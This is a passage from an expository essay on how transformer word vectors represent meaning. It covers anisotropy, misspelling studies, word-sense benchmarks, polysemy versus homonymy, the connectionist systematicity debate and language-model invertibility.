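Real models resemble the shifted toy example. Their vectors occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words point in similar directions. In GPT-2, randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words in the same layer from each word's self-similarity. A self-similarity of 0.95 indicates little variation if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the word's vectors in different contexts are less alike than those of random words.

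The correction removes the false impression but doesn't restore the original figure. In the shifted toy example it gives 0.996 − 0.984 = 0.012, while the value before the shift was 0.6. Another common remedy is to subtract the average vector. The average of the four shifted vectors is (11, 11), and after subtracting it the two occurrences of "bank" point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Their cosine is therefore 0.996, 0.6 or −1, depending on the origin. An average over thousands of words would be less sensitive to any single word, but cosine always depends on the choice of origin.

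After the correction, self-similarity was lower in the upper layers of all three models, and close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer, so the upper layers produce vectors that are more specific to their context. In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more alike in the upper layers, but in BERT they mostly became less alike, and in GPT-2 they were no more alike than those of random words. The upper layers therefore don't just blend a word with its neighbours, as the toy does.

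The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", none of which is a homonym. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes more from the variety of a word's contexts than from the number of its meanings. This undermines the usual argument from "bank", whose vector changes between rivers and money, because the vector for "the" also changes between sentences without "the" taking on a new meaning in each.

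Ethayarajh also measured how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors, using the share of their total squared length that lies along the single best direction. For the two original toy vectors for "bank", the direction of (1, 1) captures 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. Ethayarajh reports that the average share, corrected for the cone, was under 5 per cent in every layer of the three models. He took this as further evidence that the models don't assign each use of a word one of a few sense vectors.

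The 5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with that definition. If a word's vectors have equal lengths, the share can't be smaller than their raw self-similarity. In most layers of GPT-2, self-similarity must have been above 0.6, since even the similarity between random words reached 0.6, yet the paper gives an uncorrected share of about 30 per cent. The calculation probably subtracted each word's average vector first, as standard principal component analysis does. In that case, the figure measures how the word's occurrences vary around their average vector, and that average might be a decent replacement for many of them. Static vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's lower layers beat older static vectors on most standard tests.

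### The dispute over the narrow cone

Researchers call the crowding anisotropy, and they still disagree about its cause. Ethayarajh suggested that it was inherent to making vectors contextual, or at least a by-product, but earlier work had found that word2vec's static vectors are unevenly spread too. Others attributed it to learning to predict words when most words are rare. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) found in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* that it also appears in language models with training goals that should avoid this effect, and in transformers trained on data other than text.

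The following year Godey and colleagues located the source in self-attention. They acknowledge in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) that they show factors that go together with the cone but don't prove what causes it. Self-attention can't be the only cause, because ELMo and Mamba-130M, a small model of a newer type, both have a cone without using self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba-130M's internal states, compared with about 0.99 for averaged BERT vectors. These correspond to typical angles of about 0.8 degrees for Mamba-130M and 8 degrees for BERT.

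It is also unclear whether the cone does harm. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites a large comparison in which correcting it did not improve performance on practical tasks by a statistically significant amount. One explanation is that the vectors are spread evenly within smaller clusters, which leaves room for fine distinctions even though the whole space is crowded. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that the cone helps by concentrating information in fewer dimensions.

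The amount of anisotropy varies greatly. On a collection of physics texts, *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) found average cosines from just below 0.1 to slightly above 0.2 in three versions of BERT, far from the 0.99 that others report for averaged vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in the next highest. Whatever the cause, a raw cosine of 0.9 can mean quite different things in two models, and it is not a percentage of shared meaning in either.

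### One wrong letter

A reader who sees "contelders" in an article about a boxing title will understand it as "contenders" and may not notice the mistake. If contextual vectors mainly recorded what a word means in its sentence, the misspelling should hardly affect them. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) tested this in *Semantics or spelling?* on 68,725 words from Wikipedia articles. They replaced one random letter in each word and compared the final-layer vectors before and after, first for the word alone and then for the word within the same 100 words of text.

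Because of the cone, they used rank correlation as well as cosine similarity. Rank correlation compares only how the numbers in two vectors are ordered by size, so a few very large entries can't dominate the result. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For words that a model processes as a single piece, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5 without context and averaged only about 0.5 with it. Context raised the correlation noticeably for BERT and XLNet but barely changed it for RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2.

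Misspelling a word changes its vector mainly because the model divides the word into different pieces. BERT receives "contenders" as "contender" and "s", but "contelders" as "con", "tel" and "ders", so it starts from entirely different input vectors. Words that were already divided into many pieces kept a correlation close to 1. Most English words are divided into only one or two pieces, so misspelling affects them the most.

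Matthews and colleagues conclude that a single wrong letter destroys 40 to 60 per cent of a word's "semantic identity". This overstates the evidence, because a rank correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the meaning has been lost. Some replacements also produce a different word, such as "tank" from "bank". And recording a misspelling can help a model predict text, since a writer who makes one mistake may make another. The experiment still shows that a vector can change a great deal while a reader's understanding of the word stays the same. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The general point doesn't depend on those figures, because a vector has to carry whatever helps with prediction, which includes more than meaning.

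### Same meaning or different?

Researchers can also ask the model directly instead of examining its vectors. Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Jose Camacho-Collados designed the Word-in-Context task for this in 2019. Each item gives two sentences containing the same word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gets half of the items right, and people scored only about 80 per cent. In 2020, GPT-3 did hardly better than chance.

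Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *WiC is Not WSD* that the question is difficult partly because it doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. In one of their examples, "club" refers to a sports club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. The official answer is "same", because both are organised groups, but a model that outputs "different" has not obviously misinterpreted the word.

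They tested open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families, all well behind the best models of 2026, on two new sets of sentence pairs. The coarse set uses 20 words with clearly distinct meanings, including "bank", "bass" and "crane". The fine set uses 924 words with the closer distinctions of WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The models answered with and without a list of the word's possible meanings. These are the average scores when they also wrote out their reasoning:

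| Task | No list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different, coarse | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Same or different, fine | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Choose the meaning in one sentence, coarse | – | 92.7% |

The list helped on both sets, partly because it shows which distinctions count, though it also gives the model information about the word. Without it, the models tended to answer "different" where the official answer was "same". Human annotators reviewed some of the supposed errors and agreed with the model in 76 of 140 on the fine set and 39 of 120 on the coarse set, so even on the coarse set the answer key was wrong in a fair number of cases.

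Word-sense disambiguation is the older task of choosing a word's meaning from a list. Meconi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82.5 per cent on 400 items, while a human expert scored 91.25. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores on 4,861 items: 95.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 95.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no reliable difference among the three. Always picking the most common meaning would score 61.6. The lists normally put the most common meaning first, but shuffling them lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.23 points on average.

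Better answer keys account for part of the rise. GPT-5.5's answers would have scored 85.4 per cent by the original key and 91.8 by the revised key of 2022, which Meconi and colleagues also used. The last 3.8 points come from 211 changes made by professional lexicographers, who reviewed items where versions of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the key. This selection could favour GPT-5.5, but Claude Fable 5, released afterwards, gained 3.3 points from the same changes. The best models were already about level with Meconi's expert by the 2022 key, although the expert saw only a sample.

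The remaining cases mostly involve very fine distinctions. WordNet has one meaning of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on a Sunday. On the disputed items, all three lexicographers chose the same meaning only 35.5 per cent of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged close meanings, using a scheme from the dictionary company where most of them work, the best score rose to 98.7 per cent. This figure is more relevant to homonyms, because merging close meanings should still keep the river and money meanings of "bank" separate.

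For some items, the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which meaning a word has. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean an investigation or the document that reports it. The next sentence mentions "the report", which indicates that it means the document. Such cases seem uncommon, since adding the surrounding sentences raised the scores of two open models by less than one percentage point.

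Even a perfect score wouldn't answer Baker and Hacker's objection, since the model chooses from a list of finished meanings.

### What the vectors add

A right answer is also weak evidence about the vector for the word itself. In a GPT-type model, the vector for "bank" can't reflect the words that follow it, but the model can still answer correctly by using the vectors of later words and any reasoning it writes out. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) therefore separate what a model outputs from whether its vectors keep a word's meanings apart.

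Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied activity in the feed-forward networks of nine models, not the contextual vectors themselves. They compared pairs of sentences in which the target words shared a spelling, a meaning, both or neither. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively. By this measure, a river "bank" resembles a financial "bank" more than it resembles a synonym. The influence of spelling weakened in later layers but never disappeared.

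Fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-2's units responded very differently to a word's two meanings, but the units still held information about which meaning was intended. Ait Hou and Hwa trained a simple classifier for each of 20 ambiguous words. The classifiers identified the right meaning 88.3 per cent of the time from all the units, and 89.8 per cent from the most selective quarter. Cosine similarity across all units can therefore miss a difference that is clear in a small share of them. Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, their success shows that the information is available, but not that GPT-2 uses it.

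One way to test how a model uses a vector is to alter the vector and see how the output changes. Scott and colleagues did this in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), with three GPT-type models and pairs of texts that used a word in different senses. According to the summary by Marques and colleagues, the vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the models' predictions kept diverging. Scott and colleagues then took a vector from one text and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the other. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, one measure of the effect on the output rose from 0.24 in early layers to around 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.94 in late ones. A high late figure is partly guaranteed, because the final vector at the end of a text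 determines the next word, but this does not apply to the middle layers. Together with the misspellings, this means that cosine similarity can fail in both directions, since a large change in a vector can leave the meaning intact, and two nearly identical vectors can lead the model to continue as if the word meant different things.

The best layer to examine also depends on the model. Marques and colleagues cite work from 2024 on a 32-layer version of Llama 2, in which the vectors did best on Word-in-Context at around layers 6 to 8, whereas in BERT-type models later layers usually do better. They also cite a 2025 study in which Mosolova and colleagues tried to sort occurrences of words by sense without labelled examples. No method did better than putting all the occurrences of a word into one group. But that test used WordNet's senses, many of which are closely related, so it doesn't show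 that the two meanings of "bank" would end up together.

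## Words with related meanings, such as "book"

Grindrod uses "book" to introduce polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings. "Book" means an object when a book falls on someone's toe, but it means the text inside when a book is described as its author's greatest. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites estimates that about 84 per cent of English words are polysemous and only about 7 per cent are homonyms, so "book" is far more typical of English than a homonym like "bank".

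"School" has even more senses. *A Compositional Treatment of Polysemous Arguments in Categorial Grammar* repeats well-known examples from the linguist Manfred Bierwisch: a school can go on an outing (the people), start at 8.30 (the lessons), date from 1910 (the institution) and have a new roof (the building). The "school" in "a school of fish" is a homonym. Such related senses often follow patterns. "Chicken", "lamb" and "rabbit" all name both an animal and its meat, although "pig" doesn't, perhaps because English already has "pork". The patterns also let people make new senses on the spot, so someone who sees "alpaca" on a menu for the first time knows that it means meat.

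In this case the sentence comes closer to giving the word its content, as §60 of the *Grundlagen* says it does. "We had the alpaca with mint sauce" gives "alpaca" a meaning the diner may never have come across, whereas "The bank was muddy" selects a meaning that "bank" already had. But the new content comes only partly from the sentence, because the diner also relies on what "alpaca" meant before and on the pattern, learned from "lamb" and "chicken", of using an animal's name for its meat.

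### Two senses at once

In "The school was built on the site of a church and had just been reprimanded by inspectors", adapted from an example of Grindrod's, "school" occurs only once, but "built" applies to a building and "reprimanded" to an institution. Linguists call this co-predication. With a homonym, the result is at best a joke, as in "The bank was muddy and had raised its interest rates".

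Co-predication is hard to reconcile with the view that a sentence selects one of a word's meanings, because it uses two at once. It is also awkward for Frege, who wanted each name to stand for exactly one thing. The building and the institution are different things, because the institution could move to another building.

Hodges's construction, which derives a word's meaning from the sentences it can complete, deals with "bank" only after someone has split it into two words. Splitting doesn't work for "school". If one word meant the building and another the institution, neither would fit the sentence about the church and the inspectors, because each would make half of it wrong. If the second half contained an unspoken "it", that "it" would have to refer to an institution that nobody had mentioned. The construction works better if "school" stays one word with one meaning that suits sentences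 about both roofs and reprimands. Its meaning then comes from sentences, as Frege's principle requires, and doesn't change from one sentence to the next.

The acceptability of co-predication is a matter of degree, so it can't serve as a clean test of whether a word is polysemous or a homonym. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) collected 8,640 judgements from 192 people on how acceptable sentences with co-predication are. The average was 0.64 when the sentence combined two senses of a polysemous word and 0.41 when it combined two meanings of a homonym. When both halves used the same sense, the averages were 0.83 and 0.86.

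The same study measured cosine similarities between occurrences of the same word with different senses. In the larger version of BERT, they averaged 0.72 for polysemous words and 0.44 for homonyms, so the vectors reflect how related the senses are. But a cosine compares two occurrences, so we can't infer from these averages what happens to the vector when a single occurrence has both senses.

### A list, a core or a region

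Theories of how people store polysemous words fall roughly into three groups. In the simplest, people store a list of senses, as in a dictionary. A list can handle irregular cases, where no rule leads from one sense to another. But it would be enormous, and it couldn't include senses that nobody has used yet. It also has trouble with co-predication, because a single occurrence of a word would need two entries. And it treats polysemous words such as "book" exactly like homonyms such as "bank", although in several experiments that Trott and Bergen review, people took longer to recognise homonyms as words than they did polysemous words.

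It is also hard to say where one entry ends and the next begins. People can paint portraits, landscapes, stripes on a road or their own faces. A common test is whether one use of the verb can cover both activities. "I'm painting and Ben is too" sounds odd if one is working on a portrait and the other on a car park. But if both are trying to get the colour on evenly, the same sentence sounds fine. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins as saying "I don't believe in word senses".

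On the second account each polysemous word has one core meaning, which the context modifies. Grindrod sorts versions of it by how much the core contains:

- In the thin version, the core is too sparse to be what anyone says with the word, and the context has to fill it in. Charles Ruhl argued in 1989 that even "bear" and "hit" have a single meaning of this kind. It is difficult to state one for "school" that covers the roof, the outing and the lessons without also covering much else.
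- In the rich version, due to James Pustejovsky, the core contains more than any one use needs, and the context selects from it. The entry for "book" might include both the paper and the text. Robyn Carston objected that such entries contain so much general knowledge that nothing distinguishes them from an encyclopedia. The theory then comes close to eliminativism, on which words have no stored meanings at all.
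- In the version between them, the core is itself one of the ordinary senses and the others are modifications of it. This suits "lamb", where the animal seems basic, better than "book", where it is unclear whether the object or the text should come first.

Core theories have difficulty explaining a 2001 memory experiment by Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy. People who had seen "wrapping paper" were later worse at recognising "paper" in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". If they had stored only a shared core, the change of sense should not have mattered. A defender can reply that the extra step from the core to the newspaper sense caused the difficulty.

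The third account replaces entries with a continuous space of meanings. A homonym occupies separate points in the space, and a polysemous word occupies a region in which every point is a possible reading. This idea owes much to Jeffrey Elman, who thought that "runs" means something slightly different for a boy, a cheetah and a clock. The account allows new senses without adding entries, but it doesn't explain why the uses of "book" cluster around the physical object and the text instead of spreading evenly over the region.

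Co-predication is a problem here too, if each occurrence of a word is a single point. In the toy version of self-attention used earlier for "bank", suppose "school" is (1, 1), "inspectors" is (2, 0) and "roof" is (0, 2). When "school" appears with both of the other words, it gives all three equal weight, and the average is (1, 1), the same as before. The toy version therefore gives "school" the same vector when it is used in both senses as when its sense is undecided. A trained model has hundreds of dimensions in which to record the difference, but a researcher who measures only how close the vector is to each sense could still miss it.

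### People's judgements and the vectors

If meanings form a space, we can test whether distances in it match people's judgments of how related two meanings are. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, gave 105 students the senses of a word, with definitions and example sentences, and asked them to place related senses close together on a screen. The study covered 32 words, and each student saw 14 of them. In the students' arrangements for "table", the piece of furniture was closer to the place setting than to a table of figures.

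To get comparable distances from BERT, they used texts in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. They averaged the vectors for all occurrences of each sense and measured the cosine distance between the averages. The rank correlation with the students' distances was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. Unrelated senses were further apart than related ones in both the students' and BERT's distances. The averages conceal how far the vectors vary within a sense, so these distances describe senses rather than single uses. They also trained classifiers to identify senses from the vectors. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.992 for pairs of unrelated senses, like those of "bank", but only 0.752 for related ones, like those of "book".

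In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) compared individual uses of words. They wrote four sentences for each of 112 words, usually changing only one other word, as in "He saw a fruit bat", "a furry bat", "a wooden bat" and "a baseball bat". This gave 672 pairs of sentences. Students rated how related the word's two uses in each pair were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median rating was 4 for uses with the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different meanings of a homonym.

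The rank correlation between BERT's distances and the average ratings had a magnitude of 0.58, while a single student's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.79 on average. Unlike Nair and colleagues, Trott and Bergen found that BERT barely distinguished homonyms from polysemous words. They suggest that the natural sentences in the earlier study gave BERT more information than one changed word did. Averaging over many occurrences may also have helped.

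Distances from BERT and ELMo together explained 37 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Two facts from the dictionary, whether the uses had the same sense and whether the word was a homonym, explained 66 per cent. Compared with the students' ratings, the vectors put uses of the same sense too far apart and the meanings of homonyms too close together. Trott and Bergen infer that people sort uses into rough categories, which exaggerates some differences and shrinks others. The comparison favours the dictionary somewhat, because lexicographers are also people judging how related meanings are. It also leaves out the kind of polysemy that "book" illustrates, because Trott and Bergen dropped the pair "best-selling novel" and "thick novel" when the dictionaries listed no separate senses for them.

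Ratings may also encourage people to think like lexicographers. The 2023 study therefore measured how quickly people understood a word after meeting it in another sentence. Participants pressed a key to indicate whether a sentence such as "They liked the marinated lamb" made sense, then did the same for another sentence containing "lamb". If only stored senses matter, a change of sense should slow people down, but finer differences between contexts shouldn't. If there is only a continuous space, the distance between the uses should fully explain the differences in response time.

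Both the change of sense and the distance between BERT's vectors mattered. In the first experiment, 180 people answered the second sentence correctly 89.3 per cent of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9 per cent when it changed, taking an average of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds respectively. A larger distance also went with slower answers, even after allowing for the change of sense, but had no clear effect on accuracy. A second experiment with 187 people had the same outcome. Trott and Bergen conclude that people have a continuous space of meanings, which sense categories distort by pulling uses of one sense together and pushing different senses apart.

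They also tried to produce the distortion without a dictionary, by shrinking the BERT distances that fell below a cutoff and stretching those above it. This predicted response times worse than the original distances did. Using the dictionary's senses to decide what to shrink and stretch worked better. They take this as evidence that the categories depend on something beyond patterns in text, such as what people see and do. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that cosine distances in BERT don't contain the categories, but a better model might have them.

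Newer models come closer to the ratings. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open GPT-type models from 2023. They used only the nouns, for which the word that settles the meaning comes first and so isn't masked. Distances in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A model with 410 million explained 52 per cent, and the best, with 6.9 billion, explained 59.8 per cent. Rivière and Trott put human performance at 64 per cent. They used each model's best layer, which slightly inflates the scores, but most of the gap in the 2021 results has gone. It is less certain that the gap in response times has gone too. In the 2023 study, the larger version of BERT predicted the ratings better than the smaller one but the response times worse.

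Rivière and Trott also looked for the attention heads responsible. In the smallest Pythia model, one head gave words like "marinated" an average of 76 per cent of its attention when updating words like "lamb". Disabling such heads made the model worse at separating the senses. Their behaviour in the small model depended heavily on the clue's position and part of speech, but some heads in the 410-million-parameter model handled more varied clues.

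*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) collected the same kind of ratings for Spanish and compared them with Spanish and multilingual versions of BERT.

### One vector for "rock"

Grindrod argues that transformers combine two of the three accounts. The input vector is a core meaning because it is the same on every occasion and self-attention modifies it. The contextual vectors form a continuous space because a word can have any number of slightly different vectors. Günther, Bianchi and colleagues describe BERT similarly in *Meaning Modulations and Stability in Large Language Models*, with a stable core for each word and systematic shifts in context that go beyond a fixed set of senses.

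Grindrod's argument is more surprising for homonyms such as "rock", which has one input vector in a transformer although the stone and the music have little to do with each other. In one version of BERT, the input vectors closest to that of "rock", apart from "rocks", are those of "stone" (cosine similarity 0.46), "metal" (0.38) and "pop" (0.37), followed by "punk", "boulder" and "cliff" (all 0.34). The vector seems to lie between words for geology and words for music. The list of senses treats the related meanings of "book" as if they were unrelated. Grindrod thinks the transformer makes the opposite mistake by treating the unrelated meanings of "bank" as if they were related.

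Some evidence suggests that contextual vectors treat polysemous words and homonyms alike. Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics*, measured how much BERT's vectors for 496 words varied across 800 sentences, mostly from news. Words with closely related senses, such as "statement", varied about as little as words with one meaning, such as "tsunami". Words with loosely related senses, such as "field" and "home", varied a great deal, as did homonyms. The variation therefore depended on how far apart a word's senses were, with no obvious boundary between polysemy and homonymy.

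They conclude that neither polysemy nor the mere variety of a word's contexts drives the variation. Polysemy doesn't explain it, because "statement" hardly varies and "the" varies a lot. Variety of contexts doesn't either, because "yesterday" and "now" can appear almost anywhere but vary only moderately. Sevastjanova and colleagues count this last result as a failure of BERT, since they expected words with varied contexts to have varied vectors. But they also say that "yesterday" has only one meaning. If the vectors are supposed to preserve meaning, the vector for "yesterday" should stay fairly stable, and BERT's failure is instead that the vector for "the" varies so much.

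*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* found the same pattern across the layers for homonyms as for words like "mouse" and "cloud", whose computing senses grew out of older ones. This is weaker support than it looks because the study kept only sentence pairs after which a model predicted clearly different next words, which would tend to exclude closely related senses.

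Treating homonyms and polysemous words alike may not be a mistake. In their 2023 experiments, Trott and Bergen found that, after allowing for distance, a change of meaning had no reliably larger effect for homonyms than for polysemous words. They warn that they may have missed a difference, and the slower recognition of homonyms suggests that there is one. Still, part of the difference may be only that the meanings of homonyms are further apart.

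A more serious difficulty for Grindrod's argument is that a single vector can hold more than one meaning. If stone and pop music were represented by perpendicular vectors of the same length, their sum would lie halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, but anyone who knew the two directions could recover both parts. Such a vector could work as a list of two senses. Grindrod allows for something like this, citing a 2019 study by Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues in which a classifier could tell quite accurately from a word's static vector whether the word was ambiguous, as "apple" is between a company and a fruit. He notes that nobody had yet tried this on a transformer's input vectors. Until someone finds out how the senses of "rock" are stored and what attention does with them, its single input vector could be either a list of senses or a core meaning. If it is a core, the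 neighbours of "rock" suggest the rich version, since they already reflect both meanings. Grindrod leaves that question open.

The example also creates a problem for Hill (2024), who proposes in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* that an input vector represents a word's most typical meaning, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. This is plausible for "bird", but "rock" can refer to boulders or pop songs, and nothing is a typical example of both.

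A word can have endlessly many contextual vectors in the continuous space, but most of the differences between them are not differences in meaning. Even "the" can have endlessly many, and a spelling mistake is enough to produce a new one. The number of possible vectors therefore doesn't explain why people can extend the pattern of "lamb", which names both an animal and its meat, to "alpaca" but not to "pig". To explain that, one would have to show that the vectors move in the same direction from animal to meat for each word that follows the pattern.

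Grindrod's argument also depends on his assumption that models interpret sentences in their contextual vectors. He needs the model and a theory of meaning to correspond at some point before he can compare the rest. The results for polysemous words count against the claim that the interpretation is in the vectors. According to *Divergent large language model predictions*, Capone and colleagues asked chat models in 2024 to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings agreed moderately well with people's, but only weakly with the similarities between the models' own vectors. Cosine similarity may be the wrong way to read the vectors, or the models may have used information from outside them.

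In a GPT-type model, some of the meaning of "school" in context must come from elsewhere, because masking prevents the words about the church and the inspectors from affecting the vector for "school". If a model that can answer questions about both the building and the reprimand has understood anything, it has understood both senses of "school", but that understanding is not in the word's vector.

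## Coffee in a cup, and what it is for a network to preserve a meaning

Cognitive scientists were arguing about whether a vector can change with its surroundings and still preserve a meaning between 1988 and 1990, long before transformers. The question arose in a debate over connectionism, the view that thinking happens in networks of simple units with varying levels of activity. Its opponents, the classicists, held that the mind manipulates symbols that combine as words do in sentences.

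### Subtracting the cup

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, borrowed an example from the classicist Zenon Pylyshyn. At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined units that stand for features such as "hot liquid" and worked out what the subtraction would leave. The table below uses some of his features and adds a can of ground coffee for comparison. A 1 means that the unit is active.

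| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee, from the cup | Coffee, from the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dry brown powder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction removes the handle and leaves a pattern for coffee, but only for coffee in a cup. The same procedure with the can gives a different pattern, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. Smolensky adds the examples of coffee on a tree and coffee in a man, and says that the patterns have a family resemblance. A network can process them in similar ways because of what they share, so approximate sameness serves many of the purposes that exact sameness serves for symbols.

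The feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the coffee and the cup together, not to either alone. Smolensky therefore grants that a network's state divides into parts only approximately. In a symbolic system, a symbol's context consists of the other symbols around it, while in a network the context is inside the symbol.

That is a fair description of a contextual vector. The procedure also follows the order of §60 of the *Grundlagen* by starting from a whole and deriving the content of a part. But Frege did not expect the content of "the earth" to change from one sentence to the next.

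### Whoever can think that Ann loves Bea

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bea can also think that Bea loves Ann. Classicists explain this by saying that both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. Someone who can arrange the parts one way can therefore also arrange them the other way.

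Fodor and Brian McLaughlin turned this into a dilemma for Smolensky in their reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They argued that connectionism is not an adequate basis for a theory of cognition if it can't explain systematicity. They also argued that if it explains systematicity through processes that respond to the parts of a representation, it only describes how to build a classical mind out of network units.

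They didn't think the coffee example solved the problem, because a part that changes with its surroundings is not a genuine constituent. The classical explanation works only if "Ann" is the same item in both thoughts. If a network had one item for Ann as lover and another for Ann as beloved, it could have the first without the second, and it would be a coincidence that people always have both.

Smolensky can reply that the two patterns resemble each other, but resemblance alone doesn't guarantee that a network will treat them as the same. In the table, coffee in a cup and coffee in a can share only a burnt smell, which burnt toast has too. Something else has to make both patterns count as coffee, and the objection seems right on this point.

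### Ann, Bea and four numbers

Smolensky also had a more exact proposal, the tensor product, which he described in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) and developed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Ann loves Bea", Ann fills the role of lover and Bea that of beloved. Suppose their vectors are:

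Ann = (1, 2), Bea = (3, 1), lover = (1, 1), beloved = (1, −1)

Simply adding Ann and Bea gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. The tensor product instead multiplies each number of the filler by each number of its role, then adds up the results:

Ann as lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Bea as beloved = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Ann loves Bea = (4, −2, 3, 1)

The same steps give (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Bea loves Ann", so the two thoughts now differ. We can also recover the parts. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), we multiply each pair of numbers by the lover's role, add the products, and halve the sum: (4 × 1 + −2 × 1) / 2 = 1 and (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is Ann.

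Unlike the coffee, Ann contributes the same vector, (1, 2), in both roles. This answers the objection about changing parts, but drops the feature that made the coffee example interesting.

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which Aydede (1997) examines in detail in *Language of Thought*. They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Nobody can write "Ann loves Bea" without writing "Ann", but a network can hold (4, −2, 3, 1) without holding Ann's vector, (1, 2), anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin infer that Ann's vector isn't there to cause anything, so no process in the network can be sensitive to it.

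Aydede points out that they treat this as obvious and never argue for it. The calculation above suggests that it is false, at least for simple cases. The calculation recovers Ann through weighted sums, which network units can compute. A unit could therefore respond to who the lover is without other units first producing Ann's vector.

Aydede still doesn't conclude that Smolensky won. He argues that how a system stores the parts is a detail of implementation. If a network's representations have a grammar and its processes respond to that grammar, it has a language of thought, whether or not the parts are literally present. On this view, Smolensky's success would put him on the second side of the dilemma.

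The participants did not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the connectionist models proposed by then met the challenge. Fodor (1997) stated in the subtitle of *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still didn't work, and McLaughlin (2009) pressed the same dilemma again in *Systematicity redux*. An explanation of systematicity does need something constant, as the classicists held, but it probably doesn't have to be visible in the representation.

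A transformer falls between the two proposals. It keeps a separate vector for each word, so whenever it represents a sentence containing "Ann", it has a vector for "Ann", as Fodor and McLaughlin require. But that vector changes with the rest of the sentence, just as the representation of coffee changes with its context. Whether anything in the vector stays the same depends on what it means for a vector to preserve something.

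### Recovering the text

In the least demanding sense, a vector preserves a text if one can recover the text from it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the vectors of GPT-type models preserve texts in this sense. Under mild assumptions, and with probability 1, these models are injective, meaning that two different texts never give the same vector at their last word.

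This is surprising because several steps inside a transformer discard information. Self-attention adds vectors, and a sum doesn't normally determine what was added. But a café bill of 5.58 can be enough to identify the order if the menu is short and the prices are irregular. Texts are like orders from a menu because they contain only words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also notes that a transformer is invertible if its inputs have to be texts, but not if any list of numbers may serve as input.

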